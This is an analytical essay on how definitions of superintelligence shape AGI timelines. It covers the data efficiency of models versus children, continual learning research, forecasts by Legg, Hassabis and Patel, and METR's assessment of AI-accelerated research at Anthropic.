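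Suppose the students get 60 cases right, the scholars get 80, and the machine gets 60 under the tightest limits. If the machine reaches 95 when it can do a thousand times as much thinking and keep a perfect record of it, speed and memory have taken an ordinary learner well past the best people in this subject. If its score levels off at 70, the scholars can do something that more time and memory don't supply. The examiners would then have to repeat the test in other subjects, including some where a learner has to wait months to find out whether an answer was right.

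## Whether current systems qualify, and what follows for timelines

Noah Smith thinks that companies already sell something very like the combined system. In a March 2026 essay, which Asia Times republished, he points out that computers could remember and calculate far better than people long before anyone called them intelligent. They lacked language, concepts and the ability to find patterns in messy material. Language models added roughly human-level versions of these abilities to the speed and memory computers already had. These systems can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its main conclusions, and they can be experts in every subject at once. No person can do either, so Smith calls them superintelligent, and he would still do so if their judgement never got much better than a thoughtful person's.

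In one of Smith's examples, GPT-5 was connected to an automated laboratory, where it proposed experiments, learned from the results and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. A commentator he quotes estimates that a human researcher might test 20 to 30 combinations in a good month, while the system tested 6,000 in each round. At 25 a month, one round would take a person 20 years. But much of that speed came from the laboratory, and a biologist with the same robots would also have needed far less than 20 years.

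Smith's ingredients include human-level language, pattern recognition and conceptual analysis, which are skills, whereas the combined system starts from human-level skill acquisition. A model could have every skill he lists because its training covered them, and still be slow to learn one that its training left out. He also bets that AI could take control of the Earth today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, capable robots, and automated production of more AI. By making long-term memory a condition, he implies that current systems lack a lasting memory of their own experience, which the combined system has by definition.

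### Jagged and strange intelligence

The main objection to Smith's claim is that a superintelligence must be better than people in virtually all domains, and current models aren't. Smith himself calls their abilities jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A model may do in minutes an analysis that takes a doctoral student days, then build on an assumption no student would make. If an employer has to pay someone to catch such mistakes, the model doesn't meet the definition.

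Smith replies that human abilities are jagged too. He says that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and that his rabbit can tell sounds apart better than he can, yet nobody concludes that humans aren't intelligent. The chimpanzee example is doubtful, since people match the best-known chimpanzee's performance after practice. Humans took over the planet without being better than other animals at everything.

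This is a good argument about power, since a machine could be dangerous without being better than people at everything, but it doesn't justify calling current systems superintelligent. A definition that requires superiority in "virtually all domains" allows minor exceptions, such as a rabbit's better hearing, but the exceptions for current AI include much of what people do at work, such as running a small business for a year or fixing a boiler.

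*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes how the philosopher Susan Schneider divides "hyperintelligent" AI into superintelligence and *savant systems*, which are superhuman in some respects and well below human level in others. Her examples of savant systems include chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have a broader range of abilities than narrow programs like chess engines. She warns that people who wait for AI to behave just like a person before they expect superintelligence may be caught off guard. A savant system might never behave that way, because developers would have to make it worse at some things to give it a humanlike mix of abilities.

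Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and reject the idea of a linear progression from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. Because there are many kinds of both and no neutral way to weight them, any single intelligence score is partly arbitrary. They call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and patterns like AI's "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence can make absurd mistakes and still be very capable. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people also fall for optical illusions and aren't considered unable to think because of it.

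There is no neutral single score for intelligence, but superintelligence doesn't need one. A machine that beats people in every domain comes out ahead under any weighting. The weighting matters only when each side is better at something, as is the case now. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes a similar argument through a parody in which sceptics deny that a machine could ever be larger than a human because size might mean height, weight or volume. The essay suggests defining AGI as the point at which nobody can find a way in which AI is less capable than people.

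That point may never come, though. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their architecture differs from AI's, so they think hyperintelligence is much more likely than superintelligence. If they are right, the combined system, which has a person's pattern of abilities plus superhuman speed and memory, is a misleading picture of the machines companies will build. Real systems may learn some things better than any person and others worse than a child. In that case, "human-level skill acquisition" would describe them no better than "human-level intelligence" does.

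### How much more data models need than people

Human-level skill acquisition is the part of the combined system that today's models are least likely to have. Children hear roughly 10 million to 100 million words in early development, while many current models train on one trillion to ten trillion, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). That is between ten thousand and a million times as many. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel puts the ratio at close to a million. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The low end of that range gives a ratio of only about 50,000.

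The gap is smaller for basic competence. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracked a small model as it trained on about 230 billion words. By the end, it scored 74% on a grammar test where guessing earns about 50%. A 13-year-old has encountered about 100 million words, roughly 2,300 times fewer. The paper offers this comparison only as a rough illustration, because children also see, touch and talk to people while they learn.

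Patel is more concerned with what happens after this general training. To teach a model a new professional skill, companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. The model may attempt each exercise hundreds or thousands of times, whereas students usually do a textbook problem once or twice. He asks readers to imagine needing decades of courses and millions of exercises to learn how to tidy up a Word document.

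*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) found that the two kinds of learner improve differently. Frank used parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children and modelled the odds that a child says a given word as proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If every hearing of a word counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when age doubled. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a zoo visit.

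Frank then trained versions of the language model GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children. For these models κ stayed around 1, so they didn't become better at learning words as they learned more of them. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because GPT-2 is old and small, and children's brains and speech also mature over these years. Frank's results are still a reason to think the gap comes from the learning method as well as the choice of training material.

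If part of the acceleration in children's learning comes from using what they know to learn more, as Frank suggests, then human-level skill acquisition isn't a fixed quantity, which complicates the hypothetical. A person eventually stops getting better at learning, or dies. A machine that learned in the same way and then studied a thousand fields might end up learning faster than any person, even though it started with no better method. However, Frank's data stop at the age of three, and nobody knows how far the acceleration would go.

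### Whether evolution explains the gap

Comparing a child with an untrained network may be unfair, since evolution has been preparing brains for hundreds of millions of years. On this view, a model's general training corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and the fair comparison is between how a trained model and a person learn a new skill. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours, for example, has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects, roads and other people behave. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes a version of this argument.

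A 2018 experiment described in the essay shows how much this preparation helps. Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that ladders no longer looked like ladders and objects no longer stood out from the background. People who had finished the original in under two minutes needed more than 20 for the altered version, and their exploration became almost random. The changes had little effect on a learning program that had never relied on most of these cues.

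Patel replies that the human genome has very little room to store the results of evolution. Its three billion or so letters, at two bits each, fit in less than a gigabyte, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution can't have passed down anything like a trained network, so it must have supplied something more compact, such as good learning rules or the right drives. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* accepts the limit on space and gives curiosity as an example of a drive that could make learning more efficient.

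The essay also attributes some of the gap to size. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion to 150 trillion connections, compared with an estimated five trillion to ten trillion parameters in a leading model, and larger models need less data. A formula from DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 shows how much less:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The study modelled a language model's prediction error as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. It estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. When a developer splits a fixed amount of computing optimally between size and data, the size term A/N^α is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. It would therefore need 1.82^(1/0.28),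 or about 8.5, times less data. A model 20 times larger, roughly the size of a brain, would need about 4.5 times less.

Patel puts the limit at a factor of about ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. This is partly persuasive, because a factor of ten is small next to a gap of ten thousand or more. But the formula measures how well a model predicts the next word, which people do worse than models, so it may be a poor guide to how much data a model needs to become a competent lawyer.

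Other techniques help more in small worlds such as Atari games. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict the consequences of its actions and practises partly in its own simulations. After the equivalent of two hours of play, its typical score on a set of Atari games was above the human baseline. In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the researcher Steven Byrnes objects that simulated practice still counts as practice when one compares machines with people. In his fairer version of the driving example, nobody can take a general learning program, let it spend 18 years in virtual worlds and with books and videos, then give it 30 hours in a car and get a competent driver.

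Preparation therefore explains why the most extreme ratios are misleading, but not why a trained model still needs so much material to learn its next skill. As Patel puts it, an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. Models learn slowly when they have to retain what they learn, although one that has just read the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool can often use the tool correctly at once, while the manual is still in its context.

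### Learning within a context and learning that lasts

A model learns within a context when it uses material in its context window, such as a manual or the earlier moves of a game. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, and whatever it worked out is lost when the conversation ends unless it is saved. GPT-6 Astra achieved its human-level results on unfamiliar games through this kind of learning. Continual learning requires lasting changes to the system.

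The difference matters because the combined system studies each field for 5,000 hours. If the gifted student spends a fifth of that time reading, at 15,000 words an hour, that comes to 15 million words, or around 20 million tokens. The largest context windows that Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions hold about two million tokens, so the reading for one field would fill ten of them, and the practice would need more space still.

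Changing the weights is hard because new learning tends to overwrite old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer describes several ways around it. Developers can mix old material with the new, add small trainable layers on top of a frozen model, or let the model search a database of notes. These methods work well for small updates. But a model that relies on notes has to keep rereading them, and notes are a poor way to preserve a skill. A surgeon, for example, couldn't retain an operating technique just by writing it down.

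Google has tried more ambitious designs. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when it receives unexpected input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, uses some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the newer design was no breakthrough and probably made the model "forget a little bit less". The largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the tests didn't check whether it could learn new skills in the real world.

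Early in 2026, insiders disagreed about how close the field was to solving continual learning. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted a satisfying solution within the year, while Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argued that methods that change a model's weights may be closer than most people assume. In July, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field still treats continual learning largely as a problem of managing context.

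In November, *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) described a model with 27 billion parameters that studied its own failures on maths problems. The model found an internal pattern that separated the answers it finished from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern in its weights. Its score on 490 new problems then rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct answers. The improvement was permanent and needed no human engineer. However, the model seems to have corrected a bad habit, which is much easier than learning a new subject without damaging what it already knows.

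Current systems therefore have part of what the combined system needs. Within a context, they can learn about as efficiently as people, at least in small games, but their lasting learning is far less efficient and mostly happens before release. Smith's claim is true if superintelligence requires only superhuman results in many fields, but not if it requires the ability to take up a new occupation and get better at it from year to year.

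Companies may not mind that models learn inefficiently. Patel points out that a human who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would be unemployable. A model can do this once, and the company can spread the cost over billions of uses. Inefficient learning is a serious handicap only in jobs where problems keep arising that nobody could have prepared training for.

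### How the definition moves the date

If human-level skill acquisition combined with superhuman speed and memory counts as superintelligence, there is no interval between human-level learning and superintelligence. Under any other definition, something more has to happen first.

This schedule is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a machine that learns as well as a gifted student, and retains what it learns, appears in January 2030 and runs a thousand times faster than a person. Suppose also that the best people in each of 1,000 fields have each put in 20,000 hours of study and practice. Matching that in every field would take 20 million hours, which 100 copies could complete in a little more than eight days if they pooled what they learned. But some practice involves waiting for real trials, harvests and lawsuits, so the schedule allows two years for it. Finally, suppose that human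 researchers working at their 2025 pace would need ten more years to find a way of learning that is better than any person's.

| Definition of superintelligence | What has to happen after January 2030 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The combined system itself | Nothing | January 2030 |
| Better than the best people in nearly every field | Two years of practice | January 2032 |
| Learns better than any person | Ten years of research, done at twice the 2025 pace | January 2035 |
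| Learns better than any person | The same research, done at ten times the 2025 pace | January 2031 |

So three people who agree about every event in the schedule could give dates for superintelligence five years apart. The order can also change if research runs at ten times its former pace, because the better learner then arrives a year before the fast student finishes practising. The 2032 date also assumes that long study can take an ordinary learner past the best people. If it can't, that definition also can't be met until systems learn better, and the same is very likely true of the DeepMind standard of beating tens of thousands of experts.

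Superhuman performance could come before human-level learning. If companies can prepare enough training material for nearly every field, they could build a system that outperforms the best people in each but learns new things slowly. A forecaster who defines superintelligence by performance but expects it only when the combined system arrives, say in 2030, might then have predicted too late a date.

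### What the forecasts are about

Two of the best-known forecasts come from co-founders of DeepMind and appear to conflict. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, which means late 2028 or 2029.

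Legg and Hassabis are forecasting different things. Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what was known in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Almost no human could pass that test. A machine with a gifted student's ability to learn might meet Legg's standard within days of starting to study but never meet Hassabis's, unless a very large amount of ordinary thinking can produce what Einstein's did. Hassabis's date may therefore already include some of the time needed to get from typical human ability to superintelligence, and anyone who adds the full interval to his date would count that time twice.

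Patel's dates are the closest to a forecast of the combined system because they concern learning. In June 2025 he gave even-odds dates of 2028 for an AI that could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager, and 2032 for one that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. That December he expected companies to announce something they would call continual learning within a year, but thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years. In his 2026 essay he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He thinks a system that learned every job at once might quickly become superintelligent in practice, so his date for human-level learning is nearly a date for superintelligence.

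The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates the stages more carefully. The model it published at the end of 2025 has three milestones: AI that can do all of a company's coding, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence. To reach the third, an AI's lead over the best humans must be twice their lead over the median professional.

If superintelligence requires a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional, whether the combined system would qualify depends on how the lead is measured. Suppose the best programmer works three times as fast as the median one. If doubling the lead means applying that factor of three twice, the system must work nine times as fast as the best programmer. A machine that runs a thousand times faster than a person would pass, even if it were otherwise no better than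 the median programmer. But suppose the lead is measured as a difference in scores, and the median lawyer decides 50 of 100 hard cases correctly while the best decides 70. The machine would then have to get 110 right, which is impossible. The test therefore needs a scale that extends far enough above the best human's score, and on many such scales speed alone would be enough to pass.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, asks how many months will separate AGI from superintelligence. The interval begins with "weak" AGI, a system that passes a short list of tests, including a conversation test, a school exam and an old video game. It ends when an AI can do anything people could do in 2021 as well as the best of them, even if no better. A model could pass the first tests using skills it already has and still learn very slowly, so the interval includes any time needed to reach human-level learning.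 A long forecast is therefore no evidence that the step from human-level learning to superintelligence will be slow.

### Evidence on the length of the interval

If superintelligence requires learning better than a person does, when it arrives depends on how fast AI research goes once AI does much of it. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

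The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

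Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Not all acceleration comes from AI doing research, either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which were largely a human invention. But Anthropic's own statements broadly agree with METR's. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

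Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) says much the same in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and notes that a doubling by now is several months ahead of the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*.

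A simple calculation shows how such an early date can arise. At double speed, the past year brought two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Suppose that this progress doubled the speed again, to four times the old pace, and that every further two years' worth does the same. The next doubling then takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the time keeps halving, so all later doublings fit within the next 12 months. Suppose instead that each doubling takes twice as much progress as the one before. The next doubling then needs four years' worth of progress, which takes a year at four times the old pace. Every later doubling also takes a year. Progress still speeds up in this case, but nothing explosive happens in 2027, and one observed doubling isn't enough to determine which case is right.

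METR's finding also concerns tasks with clear answers, and a model can improve at those by training on more of them. An index of such tasks could rise twice as fast while lasting learning hardly improved. According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. The acceleration at Anthropic suggests that the first part is going well, even though the models doing the work don't learn as efficiently as people. It is weaker evidence about the second part. If that part succeeds, better-than-human learning could arrive soon after human-level learning, since researchers who know how to close a gap of ten thousand times or more have no obvious reason to stop exactly at the human level.

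### An economy that has changed little

In July 2026 Smith still thought that superintelligence had arrived, under whatever name, but he was puzzled that people still commuted, sat in front of computers and collected their pay much as before. AI hadn't significantly disrupted employment, and productivity growth was decent but unremarkable. He quoted the investor Clifford Sosin, who also believed that superintelligence was here and found it surprisingly incremental.

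Even if machines were better than people at virtually everything, companies might not replace their staff right away, so the lack of replacement doesn't rule out that machines meet a definition based on ability. Laws, habits and old software all slow adoption, and a company may need years to reorganise around a new kind of worker. Many of the year's most impressive results also came after July, and they were in mathematics, which employs few people.

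Jagged ability explains the puzzle better than slow adoption alone. If AI could do 5% of all paid work perfectly and for free, and the people it freed moved to equally valuable work, output would rise by about 5%. Spread over five years, that is about 1% a year, which is roughly decent but unremarkable growth. The gain would be the same whether the AI was slightly better than people at that 5% or a million times better, because the other 95% would still need people.

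The combined system would be different because it could learn the other jobs, or at least the desk jobs among them. If an affordable one had been available to companies since March, employment among accountants and lawyers probably would not have stayed so steady for long. This steady employment is therefore modest evidence that no such system exists yet. It is stronger evidence against the claim that today's models learn like people than against the claim that they are superhuman at many things.

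The label "superintelligence" is not very informative, because people use it differently. Smith applies it to current models and predicts better science and a gradual rise in productivity. Others reserve it for something that would transform the world within months, so they conclude that it isn't here. For an employer or a government, it is more useful to know whether a system can learn an unfamiliar job in a week and still do it well a year later.
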